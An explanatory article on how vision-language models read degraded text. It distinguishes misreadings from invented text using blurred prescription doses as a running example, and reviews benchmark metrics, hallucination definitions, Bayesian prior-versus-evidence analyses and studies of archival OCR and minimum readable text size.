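# Telling misreading from hallucination in text-reading benchmarks when images are degraded

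## Reading text in images and two ways to get it wrong

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the conversion of text in an image into machine-readable characters. By the 1950s, dedicated machines did this by matching printed letters against stored templates. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text as output, now do much of this work. A user can give such a model a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a scanned letter and ask for every word. In their survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define OCR as "faithful transcription", meaning that a system should reproduce all the text visible in the image and that visual evidence should back every element of the output.

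This standard is hard to meet when text is blurred, covered, distorted or tiny, and a model can fail in two ways. It can misread the marks in the image as the wrong characters, or it can supply text that the image does not support. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions researchers use to compare models, usually record only that the answer was wrong.

Suppose a doctor writes "50 mg" on a prescription, and a phone photograph of it blurs the first digit. A patient asks a model for the dose. The model may correctly answer "50 mg". It may answer "60 mg", because the blur seems to close the lower curve of the 5 and makes it look like a 6. It may answer "10 mg", because that is a common strength for many drugs, even though the smudge is far too wide for a 1. Or it may answer "cannot read". Someone who sees only the text of the "60 mg" and "10 mg" answers can't tell that the two errors have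 different causes.

### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models share one design. Software cuts the image into small squares, or patches. A neural network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it and something of its surroundings. A second, smaller component, the projector, converts these lists into visual tokens, a form that a language model can process alongside words. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, a study of models that read blurred text, write these steps as a formula, with I for the image, E for the encoder, P for the projector and K for the resulting visual tokens:

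K = P(E(patchify(I)))

The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes the probability of each next token from the visual tokens, the user's question and the text it has already written.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 visual tokens that each cover a square 56 pixels wide. If the prescription fills the frame and "50 mg" is 50 pixels long, the entire dose can fall inside one token. The camera's blur has already removed some detail, and the averaging may remove more. The problem was worse in older encoders, which Li and colleagues note worked on images of 224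 to 384 pixels a side and could miss small characters altogether. Newer designs keep the image at its original resolution or split a page into tiles.

In the last step, the model uses what it has learned from a great deal of text about which words tend to follow which. This gives it a language prior, an expectation of what the text says before it looks at the image. If the visual tokens contain almost no information about the first digit, the drug's name and the letters "mg" still make some doses likelier than others, and the model can still produce a number. The prior often helps, as when Tang and Shin describe a blurred medicine bottle on which the "D" and the "g" of "Dosage" are impossible to tell apart by sight, but the rest of the word and the label make the reading easy. It is a less reliable guide to the dose, because a label has only a few likely headings while a drug may come in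 half a dozen strengths.

Older OCR relied much less on language. Classical systems cut a line into separate characters and compared each shape with templates or hand-designed features. The neural recognisers that followed, such as CRNN, score each possible character for every narrow vertical slice of a word's image. A decoding rule then merges repeats and drops blanks, so the output stays tied to the slices. Tang and Shin describe a conventional pipeline as decoding each region of text on its own, with any language model used only afterwards to correct spelling, without access to the image. *PP-OCRv6* (2026), which reports on a recent recogniser of this kind, shows images with odd spellings or repeated letters that the recogniser copied exactly and several vision-language models "corrected". The recogniser's own developers picked those examples, so they illustrate the difference but do not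 measure it. The two families also overlap somewhat, since some specialised recognisers, such as PARSeq and ABINet, contain small language models of their own.

### Scoring a transcription

The usual measures are based on edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Character error rate is this number divided by the length of the reference transcription, the text that the benchmark scores the answer against.

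character error rate = edits ÷ length of reference

The rate can exceed 100 per cent when the output is much longer than the reference. Word error rate applies the same calculation to whole words.

Datasets of questions about documents often use a similarity instead, so that higher is better. It divides the edit distance by the length of the longer of the two strings and subtracts the result from one:

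similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer string

An answer scores zero if the number of edits is at least half the length of the longer string. When a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. The average score over all questions is called the average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS).

The reference "50 mg" has five characters, counting the space. "60 mg" and "10 mg" each differ from it by one substitution, so each has a character error rate of 1/5 and a similarity of 1 − 1/5.

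| Output | Edits | Character error rate | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 60 mg | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10 mg | 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 500 mg | 1 | 20% | 0.83 |
| cannot read | 10 | 200% | 0 |

The look-alike and the unsupported dose get the same score. "500 mg", ten times the dose, scores slightly higher than either on similarity, because the edit distance is divided by the length of the longer string and the extra digit increases that length. "Cannot read" scores lowest, although it is the safest answer to give a patient when the digit can't be recovered.

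The same thing happens on real pages. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models with traditional recognisers on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic. On the Greek pages, Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar material, and LightOnOCR-1B, a vision-language model, had the same median character error rate of 4.1 per cent. Their word error rates were 11.7 and 17.8 per cent respectively, a difference that the character error rates alone don't show. Across the study, when vision-language models replaced a word, they produced a real word of the language more often than traditional recognisers did. Only vision-language models repeated text endlessly, emitted formatting code or wrote in the wrong script.

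### What ordinary benchmarks contain

The OCRBench family is typical of the tests developers use to report reading ability. *OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,000 questions of five kinds: recognising words, answering questions about text in everyday scenes, answering questions about documents, extracting fields, and transcribing handwritten formulas. The source datasets include street signs, book covers, handwritten lines, charts, nutrition labels, noisy scans of forms, and receipts from which the model must extract the company, date, address and total. Some images show partly covered words.

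Models tend to add explanation to their answers, which lowers their scores under both exact matching and ANLS even when the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues therefore count an answer as right if the reference appears anywhere in it, and they drop questions whose answers have fewer than four symbols, to limit accidental matches. If the reference is "50 mg", this rule marks both "60 mg" and "10 mg" wrong but accepts "150 mg", because it contains "50 mg".

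*OCRBench v2*, by Fu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), is ten times as large as its predecessor, with 10,000 questions covering 23 tasks. Another 1,500 images are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. The benchmark uses the containment rule for answers of fewer than five words, ANLS for longer answers, and a group of measures including edit distance for long passages. On the official leaderboard for March 2026 (*OCRBench v2*, 2026), the best average is 68.1 out of 100 in English and 66.2 in Chinese. Those averages include other abilities, such as locating text on the page and doing arithmetic. For recognition alone, the best English score is 76.4.

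Neither benchmark was easy when it appeared, and both show that unusual text is harder to read. Fu and colleagues found that one model, InternVL3-14B, recognised 79.1 per cent of common kinds of text but only 46.7 per cent of rare kinds, which include covered words, dot-matrix print and the distorted letters of CAPTCHAs. The additional errors on rare text could be look-alikes, made-up words or a mixture of the two, and the scores do not distinguish between them.

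### What counts as a hallucination

Before researchers can record it, they have to agree on a name. The usual word for made-up output is "hallucination". Everyone would apply that word to the unsupported "10 mg", but researchers disagree about whether it also covers "60 mg".

The narrowest usage of "hallucination" covers only errors with no visual basis. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) classifies reading an "e" as a "c" in a damaged image as an ordinary recognition error, and producing a word that fits the context but appears nowhere on the page as a hallucination. By this definition, "60 mg" is a recognition error.

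Other definitions start from the condition of the image. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, count information as hallucinated if the model presents it as perceived when the evidence is absent or damaged. This includes a "60 mg" read off a smudge and, taken literally, a "50 mg" that the model guessed correctly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, use a less strict standard, asking the model for every character that a person could still recognise and a blank for the rest.

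In its broadest use, "hallucination" covers every wrong answer that a model states as fact. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, define it as content that the image contradicts or does not support. Their annotators use separate labels for things that are not in the image and for misreadings of text that is. They mark factual claims that nobody could verify from the image, but not hedges such as "it looks like". Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, used the same labels in a competition for which 27 teams built hallucination detectors. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, also include "Wrong Reading" among their eight types of hallucination.

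Two papers can report very different hallucination rates for the same behaviour because they define hallucination differently. Suppose a model is shown 100 blurred doses. It reads 80 correctly, gives look-alikes for 12, makes up 5 and declines to read 3. Its hallucination rate is 5 per cent under the narrow definition and 17 per cent under the broad one. These counts aren't enough to calculate the rate under Hwang and colleagues' definition, which also depends on how badly each image was damaged.

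Plainer terms get around the problem:

- A **misreading** is a failure of perception. The model responds to marks in the image but takes them for other characters, as with "60 mg".
- An **invention** is a hallucination in the narrow sense. The model presents text as read although the image does not support it, as with "10 mg". (Mickus and colleagues use "invention" more widely, for objects and events as well as text.)
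- A **grounding error** is any answer that the image does not support, even if it happens to be right.

"Misreading" and "hallucination" describe how a model arrived at an answer, while "grounding error" describes only whether the image supports the answer, which is easier to judge. A model that answers "50 mg" when a digit is too degraded for anyone to read has made a grounding error, even when the benchmark gives it full marks. A model that reads a perfectly clear 5 as a 6 has also made a grounding error, because the image supports only the 5. A judge who finds a grounding error therefore still has to determine whether misreading or hallucination produced it.

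Text in an image is legible when it is clear, partly legible when it is damaged but people can still read it, and unrecoverable when nobody could determine it from the image. The right response to unrecoverable text is abstention, which means leaving a blank or stating that the text cannot be read.

### Different repairs, different risks

A model that misreads small or blurred digits may improve with a closer photograph, an enlarged crop or an encoder that keeps more detail. If a coffee stain covers a digit on the only copy of a prescription, none of these can recover it, and the model needs to abstain. Improving the encoder will not by itself make the model do so.

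*Detached Skip-Links and R-Probe* (2026) separates two possible causes of error inside a model that reads the non-word "appie" as "apple". The encoder may have lost the fine detail that distinguishes the "i" from an "l", or the detail may have survived in a form that the language model uses poorly. Developers would need to work on the encoder in the first case and on its connection to the language model in the second, but a score on the final text doesn't distinguish the two. These causes also don't correspond exactly to misreading and invention, because lost detail can lead a model either to mistake one shape for another or, if too little remains, to fall back on what is likely.

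A simple repair is to ask a language model to correct the transcription without seeing the image. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried this on seven systems. It significantly improved four of them in Greek and significantly worsened six in Arabic. The results probably vary because the corrector can detect a misreading that produces a non-word but not a fluent invention, and it may itself replace an accurate but unusual word with a more common one.

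People who check transcriptions face the same asymmetry. In running prose, a misreading often produces a visible error such as "tahlet" for "tablet". Unsupported words that fit the sentence are harder to spot, and Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that they can pass into digital editions, search indexes and later scholarship as if they were faithful readings. This difference mostly disappears with numbers, because "60 mg" is as well formed as "10 mg". A misread digit still resembles the one on the page, so a pharmacist who suspects an error has only a few digits to consider. An invented dose can be any amount that is common for the drug, so it will look reasonable.

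## Why a wrong transcription does not reveal its cause

On the blurred prescription, "10 mg" was clearly invented because the smudge was far too wide for a 1. Most errors are harder to classify. Suppose a second prescription says "70 mg", but only a slanting stroke remains of the first digit, and it could belong to a 7 or a 1. If a model answers "10 mg", it may have misread the stroke as a 1 or supplied the drug's usual dose. It may also have done some of both, in which case neither label fully describes the error.

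### Evidence and expectation

Information theory offers a way to make "some of both" exact. The noisy-channel model treats an image as text that has passed through something that garbles it, and reading as the attempt to recover the original. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, a thesis from 1996, describes OCR in this way, with a channel that turns text into image data. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible text:

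P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, is how probable these marks would be if the page had that text. The second, the prior, is how probable the text was before anyone looked at the page. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader multiplies the two factors for each candidate text and scales the results so they add up to one.

Programs that correct OCR output have long kept the two factors separate. According to *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches* (Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues, 2021), such a program multiplies an "error model" by a "language model" and picks the word with the highest product. The garbled signal here is usually the recogniser's output, not the image itself. Developers can build the error model by lining up OCR output with the correct text and counting the confusions, such as "link" coming out as "bnk". Anyone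 who wants to know why the program chose a word can look up both numbers. According to *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2024), researchers split up the probability of a word given the signal because limited data and training methods made it hard to estimate directly. A vision-language model does estimate that probability directly, one token at a time, and the two factors never appear separately.

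Suppose the drug comes in only two doses, 10 mg and 70 mg, and nine in ten prescriptions are for 10 mg. The stroke fits a 7 better than a 1, by 0.6 to 0.4.

70 mg: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

10 mg: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

P(10 mg | image) = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

The reader answers 10 mg with a probability of about 0.86, although the page says 70 mg and the pixels match 70 mg better. If the reader had initially thought both doses equally likely, the stroke alone would have been enough for it to answer 70 mg. It would also have answered 70 mg, despite its prior, if the photograph had been sharp enough for the stroke to fit a 7 more than nine times as well as a 1. The error is partly a failure of perception and partly reliance on expectation, and the arithmetic gives no reason to call either one the real cause.

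The table shows how the answer changes as the digit fades, with the same prior throughout.

| First digit | Fit with 70 mg : 10 mg | Probability of answering 10 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.99 : 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Slightly blurred | 0.9 : 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Badly blurred | 0.6 : 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Totally blurred | 0.5 : 0.5 | 0.90 |

Under total blur the image fits both doses equally well, so a reader has only the prior to go on. If it always picks the likelier dose, it answers 10 mg every time. All of these answers are grounding errors, including the correct ones, because none is based on evidence from the image. A benchmark that compared them with the reference transcription would report 90 per cent accuracy, and every mistake would affect a patient who needs the unusual dose.

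Judged on accuracy alone, this reader is right to answer 10 mg. Among prescriptions with a stroke as badly blurred as the one above, six in seven are for 10 mg, so a reader that always answered 70 mg would be wrong more often. But this reader's best guess looks exactly like a transcription.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) distinguishes filling in text that the model cannot see from overriding visible text because it is improbable. Total blur isolates the first, and experiments that print clear but unlikely text isolate the second. The badly blurred digit lies in between. Plain misreading is a third possible cause, since a model with no expectations about the dose will also answer "10 mg" if its vision encoder makes the stroke look more like a 1 than a 7.

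### Low error rates in a dictatorship's archive

Gardella and colleagues tested OCR on documents in which a wrong name can do harm. The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most are typewritten reports and other papers from government agencies, and historians and human rights investigators rely on them. Uruguay's national human rights institution authorised the release of 175 page images, which became the test set. The scans contain only black and white pixels, with heavy noise and overlapping marks.

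The researchers compared 17 systems: four traditional recognisers, ten vision-language models built for documents and three general-purpose ones. Because the archive was sensitive, they ran everything on their own machines, which excluded models available only through a company's servers. If a system accepted free-form instructions, they prompted it to preserve the original spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable.

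The table gives error rates in per cent for eight of the systems.

| System | Type | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (reasoning mode) | General vision-language | 1.72 | 11.17 | 5.01 |
| Gemma 4 | General vision-language | 3.27 | 10.06 | 9.40 |
| Surya-OCR | Document vision-language | 4.00 | 8.87 | 11.38 |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74 | 10.23 | 25.15 |
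| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Document vision-language | 6.20 | 22.45 | 16.14 |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18 | 10.87 | 22.42 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86 | 20.92 | 29.63 |
| EasyOCR | Traditional | 20.70 | 25.41 | 62.28 |

The best vision-language models are well ahead on a typical page, but their lead mostly disappears in the mean character error rates, where DocTR does slightly better than Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode. This is because very large errors on a few pages raise the vision-language models' means. Some models skipped large parts of a document, and others got stuck repeating text, often after a long row of dots.

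DocTR and DeepSeek-OCR2 have similar median character error rates, but DocTR gets a quarter of the words wrong and DeepSeek-OCR2 about a sixth. This suggests that DeepSeek-OCR2's wrong characters are concentrated in fewer words, as they would be if the model tends to either get a word entirely right or replace it. However, skipping a line would also concentrate the errors. On the Greek pages that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested, the traditional recogniser instead had fewer wrong words at an equal character error rate, so the gap between character and word error rates is not a reliable sign of hallucination.

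Gardella and colleagues classify errors using the narrow definition of hallucination, which excludes visual confusions, but they also count plausible text that contradicts the image. These two rules can conflict. If "70 mg" is transcribed as "10 mg", the result is plausible and contradicts the page, but it may also be an ordinary confusion of 7 and 1. Someone using the definition to classify this error would already have to know its cause.

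Several models silently but inconsistently corrected the typists' spelling mistakes. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode changed "avejas" to "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" as it was. A typed "v" doesn't look much like a "b", so the language prior is the likely cause. DocTR kept the typed spelling, apart from its own recognition errors. Surya-OCR corrected less than the other vision-language models, but when the marks were ambiguous it often output English words in these Spanish documents. That is closer to the case of the badly blurred 7, where the image provides so little evidence that the model's expectations determine the output.

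**Spurious text.** One page in the study has a patch with no recoverable text, where most of the vision-language models still wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which Gardella and colleagues take as a sign that the words came from language priors. Noise could also cause different errors in different encoders. Either way, the patch had no characters to misread, so any words were unsupported. Models also added names to lists of people, even where the typing was clear.

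Some transcriptions replaced a person's name with someone else's, or one country with another, while the surrounding sentences stayed grammatical. In most of the examples the original is clearly legible, so damage to the page can't explain the error, and Gardella and colleagues point to learned expectations about names. But they also report that the substitutes usually resemble the originals, which wouldn't be the case if the model had guessed without using the image. The errors probably come from combining part of the word in the image with learned expectations about the rest.

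Such errors barely affect the score. If a page of 2,000 characters says "Uruguay" and a model writes "Paraguay", the mistake counts as three edits and adds 0.15 percentage points to the character error rate. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them. Their study shows that false names can appear in the output of systems with low error rates, but it does not show how much of Qwen 3.6's 1.72 per cent error rate is misreading and how much is invention.

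### Real words from misread letters

Whether an error is garbled or fluent does not reliably show if it is a misreading or an invention, because misread letters often spell real words. Hemmer and colleagues give the example of "post" for "cost" and cite a 2019 estimate that such real-word errors make up about 59 per cent of OCR errors. Fluent errors were therefore common before vision-language models took over much of this work.

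Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the share for both kinds of system on the same pages. They took the substitutions that changed letters, not just accents, and checked each resulting word against a list of attested words.

| System | Real words among misread words, Greek | Real words among misread words, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision-language models, pooled | 27.2% | 44.5% |
| Kraken | 17.1% | 21.9% |
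| Tesseract | 21.2% | 34.3% |

For Arabic, the order stayed the same among the 946 words that every system misread. But the difference is too small to classify any single error, and one of the vision-language models, LightOnOCR-1B, produced a smaller share of real words in Greek than either traditional recogniser. If the rates for Kraken and Tesseract show roughly how often misread letters form a word by chance, then chance would account for between half and three-quarters of the real words in the vision-language models' errors. This comparison is imperfect because linguistic expectations also influence the traditional recognisers. Kraken's Greek training material, for instance, comes from the same collection as the Greek word list.

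A better test asks how much the wrong word depended on the image. For each token a model had written, Karamolegkou and colleagues compared its probability with the image present and with the image removed:

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

Subtracting the second term removes what the model already expected and leaves the image's contribution. In the worked example, the answer is the same in all three cases, but the gain differs. The badly blurred stroke lowers the probability of "10 mg" from 0.90 to 0.86, a gain of about −0.05 in natural logarithms. Under total blur, the gain is zero. For the reader with no expectations, if the stroke raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the gain is about +0.34.

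Only three of the models gave access to the probabilities this requires. In Greek, the researchers compared errors that replaced a whole word with errors that changed only an accent or similar mark. The whole-word errors of olmOCR-2-7B depended less on the image than its accent errors did. The reverse was true for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the difference was not significant for the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. The median gain for whole-word errors was 0.17 in olmOCR-2-7B and 1.97 in Qwen3-VL-8B. If these figures are natural logarithms, the image made the wrong tokens about 1.2 times as likely in olmOCR-2-7B and about seven times as likely in Qwen3-VL-8B. The same kind of fluent error is therefore close to invention in olmOCR-2-7B and close to misreading in Qwen3-VL-8B. In Arabic, whole-word errors had the lower median gain in all three models.

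A low image gain shows that the model would probably have written the token anyway, but not that it ignored the page. In Greek, even tokens that the models read correctly had low median gains, between 0.45 and 1.12, because much of any correct text is predictable. Researchers can test the cause more directly with activation patching, which copies internal signals from a run on one image into a run on another.

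### Giving one source too much weight

A reader can also go wrong by giving too much weight to the marks or to its prior, even when it perceives the marks well and the prior is accurate. Two studies from late 2026 measure this kind of bias by comparing vision-language models with an ideal observer, a hypothetical reader that combines its evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Both pair an image with a written passage that supports a different answer, then make the image less reliable and record which answer the model prefers.

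The calculations use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For the badly blurred prescription, the stroke contributes −0.41 to the log-odds of 10 mg against 70 mg, and the prior contributes +2.20. The total is 1.79, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, as before.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, used 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to severe, and replaced between none and all of the words in the passage at random, also at six levels. This gave 36 combinations for each question. They also measured each model's preference with the image alone, with the passage alone and with neither.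 From those measurements they predicted its preference when it had both:

log-odds = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior

The researchers fitted the weights on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded and tested the formula on the other 25, using new questions. It accounted for 69 to 86 per cent of the variation in the preferences of four small open models. A rule that followed only the stronger source did much worse, so the models appear to combine evidence from both sources instead of switching between them. Fixing both weights at one, as for an ideal observer, also did worse. The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it and made the passage less relevant instead of scrambling it.

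The direction of the bias depends on the model. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of the image. The ratio was between 0.96 and 1.27 for Gemma3-4B, depending on the dataset, and between 1.06 and 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On clean inputs, the passage's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's for all four models, because the passage's answer was explicit and the image needed interpreting. A model can therefore follow the text while giving the image more weight, in which case anyone who saw only its answers would get the direction of its bias wrong.

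Of the images in this study, the scanned documents come closest to a reading task. With clean inputs, Qwen3.5-4B tended to prefer the answer in the document image. The mildest blur, with a radius parameter of two pixels, shifted its preference to the passage, while the shift was more gradual on photographs and scenes. Barua and colleagues suggest that document questions depend on fine details, which even mild blur destroys. If so, the switch can be explained without any change in how the model weights the image against the passage.

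In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) asked four open models about objects, colours and spatial relations in photographs, using 2,000 of their benchmark's 200,000 items. They crossed three levels of blur with misleading documents to estimate the weights, and used a plain grey image with no document to measure the prior.

| Model | Image weight | Text weight | Text weight ÷ image weight |
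|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 |

Here too the models are biased in different directions, InternVL3 towards the image and the two LLaVA models towards the text. All the weights are below one, so every model responded to both sources less than an ideal observer would. This makes the prior relatively more important. Suppose that a fairly sharp photograph fits "70 mg" twenty times as well as "10 mg", which gives log-odds of 3.00 for 70 mg. An ideal observer subtracts the prior's 2.20 and answers 70 mg. A reader that gives the image a weight of 0.6 and the prior its full weight gets only 1.80 from the image, which is less than 2.20, so it wrongly answers 10 mg even though its encoder worked correctly and its prior is accurate.

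Basavaraj and Chandel can separate this failure from poor perception because they know which answer each model favors, and how strongly, when given only the image. If that preference is weak, the model did not perceive the image well enough. If the final answer contradicts the sum of the model's evidence, the model combined that evidence incorrectly.

The study also used 816 mirrored pairs, in which one image shows A while its document claims B, and the other shows B while its document claims A. In 28 to 41 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the model answered with the same concept both times, so it followed neither source consistently. Testing only one half of each pair could have made this preference look like trust in the document. For prescriptions, the equivalent would be a reader that answers "10 mg" whichever dose is in the photograph.

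The study also measured a case similar to the reader that is right 90 per cent of the time under total blur. Given a heavily blurred image and a correct document, the models answered 95 to 97 per cent of questions correctly. Where removing the document changed a model's answer, the researchers substituted the answer it gave from the image alone, and accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. The models were not guessing, because the document was legitimate evidence, but many of their answers about the image could not have been supported by the image itself.

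Neither study tests transcription. The models chose between two candidate answers, but a damaged word could be read in thousands of ways. The image also competed with a passage in the prompt, which differs from a language prior learned in training. Both analyses include a term for the prior, but Barua and colleagues note that they did not vary it systematically. In one of their models, Qwen3.5-4B, the prior counted for only about half to two-thirds of what Bayes' rule requires. Given the blending they found, many errors on partly legible text are probably mixtures too, though nobody has fitted these weights to a transcription task.

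Calculating how a model weighted an image against a document requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Basavaraj and Chandel tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed Google model, on 500 of their items. Its accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent to 60.2 per cent when the document contradicted the image, but they could not calculate the weighting without token probabilities.

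## Measuring the smallest and hardest text a model can read

Researchers who can't see a model's token probabilities can still get evidence about why an answer is wrong if they know how small or distorted text has to be before the model stops reading it. For example, a model might answer "10 mg" when a prescription says "70 mg". If the digits are 40 pixels tall, and the model reads random digits of that height nearly every time, the error is unlikely to come from a lack of visual detail. The model has probably substituted the usual dose for the printed one. If the digits are 3 pixels tall, and the model never reads random digits of that height, it had no usable shapes to misread, so the dose came from the language prior. Misreadings should be most common between these extremes, where the model can make out part of each digit but not enough to identify it.

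### An eye exam with random codes

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the smallest text that seven models from four vendors could read, with a test like an optician's letter chart. Each image shows a random five-character code in black on a small white label, against a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring marks the label so that the model doesn't have to search for it. The capital letters come in ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, and the canvases in four sizes from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. With 20 codes for each combination, a model sees 800 images at each setting. For each image, it has to return the code, state whether it could read it, and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Only an exact match counts as correct.

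A model can't use its language prior to guess a random code, because the first four characters don't help predict the fifth. Vohra and Xu drew each character from a set of 22, so a blind guess at a whole code is right about once in five million tries. They left out look-alikes such as O and 0, which probably makes the codes a little easier to read than ordinary text of the same height.

For each model, setting and canvas, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of codes that the model read correctly. In the formula, h is the height of a capital letter in pixels, and a and b are the fitted numbers:

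share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b ln h))

The readable size is the height at which this curve crosses 50 per cent, h = e^(−a/b). A model still gets most characters right at that height. If errors on the five characters are independent, a 50 per cent chance of reading the whole code correctly means an 87 per cent chance for each character. The model would then read a two-digit dose correctly about three times in four.

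### How services change an image before the model receives it

Whether a model can read small text depends on the size of the whole image as well as the size of the letters, because the services that run these models limit how much image data they pass on. Recent Claude models receive at most 2,576 pixels on an image's long side and at most 4,784 visual tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is therefore shrunk to 2,212 by 1,659. Google's service turns an image of any size into at most 1,120 tokens by default, or 2,240 at Gemini's highest setting. OpenAI's default keeps the full size but rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. An 8K photograph (7,680 by 4,320) needs 32,400, so the user gets an error message instead of an answer. The service that hosts Qwen, an open model, shrinks an image only if it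 needs more than 16,384 tokens.

The table gives readable text sizes at the default settings, in pixels of the original image. Where the curve did not fit, the table gives the range of sizes within which the share of correct readings crossed 50%.

| Model | 1,024-pixel canvas | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
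| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

A phone photograph of a prescription is about the size of the 4,096-pixel canvas. If its digits are sharp and 7 pixels tall, they are just above Sonnet's limit and below Haiku's. Cropping the photograph to the label before sending it puts the digits comfortably above both limits.

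For Claude, shrinking explains most of the pattern. Haiku needs letters 14.4 pixels tall on the largest canvas, but the service shrinks that canvas, so the letters reach the model about 4 pixels tall, close to the 4.7 pixels Haiku needs on the smallest canvas. Vohra and Xu also repeated the exam with the smaller image limit of earlier Claude models. On the two largest canvases, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the old one, so if shrinking were the only cause, the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times as tall under the old limit. On the largest canvas they were 1.73 times as tall for Haiku and 1.78 times for Sonnet, but on the next largest only about 1.55 times for both.

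Something about larger images makes small text harder for Qwen to read, even when the images aren't shrunk. Its host passes the three smaller canvases to the model at full size, but the smallest text it can read still rises from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the canvas grows.

These limits also apply only to sharp print on a plain background. Tang and Shin gave models 50 pages of computer-generated eye charts and got a similar figure, with most models keeping at least 90 per cent character accuracy down to a height of about 5 pixels. In real scenes, accuracy began to fall at about 20 pixels. A model that can read the charts at 10 pixels may therefore still misread a blurred dose of the same height.

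### Codes too small to read and details lost from photographs

The models rarely claimed to have read a code when the text was far too small, although Vohra and Xu had expected them to answer confidently. Vohra and Xu took every image in which the letters, as the model received them, were less than half the readable size. They counted an answer as confident if the model claimed it could read the code or stated a confidence of at least 70. No model read any of these codes correctly. Five of the seven models gave confident answers at most 14 per cent of the time. Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 98 per cent of the time, but in every one of those answers they said the code was not readable, and their high confidence was in that judgement.

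Photographs gave a different result. Vohra and Xu put together 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, mostly about objects, each with an option saying that the image did not show enough detail to tell. They gave the models each photograph whole, and then as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. The tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. If a model answered correctly only with the tiles, the photograph contained the detail and the model had probably lost it when given the whole image.

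The table shows how the models answered those questions when they had only the whole photograph. High confidence means 70 or more.

| Model | Cannot tell | Wrong, lower confidence | Wrong, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 0% | 43% |

About half the time, each of the four models responded that it could not tell. When the models chose an answer, Claude usually reported low confidence in it, and Gemini never did.

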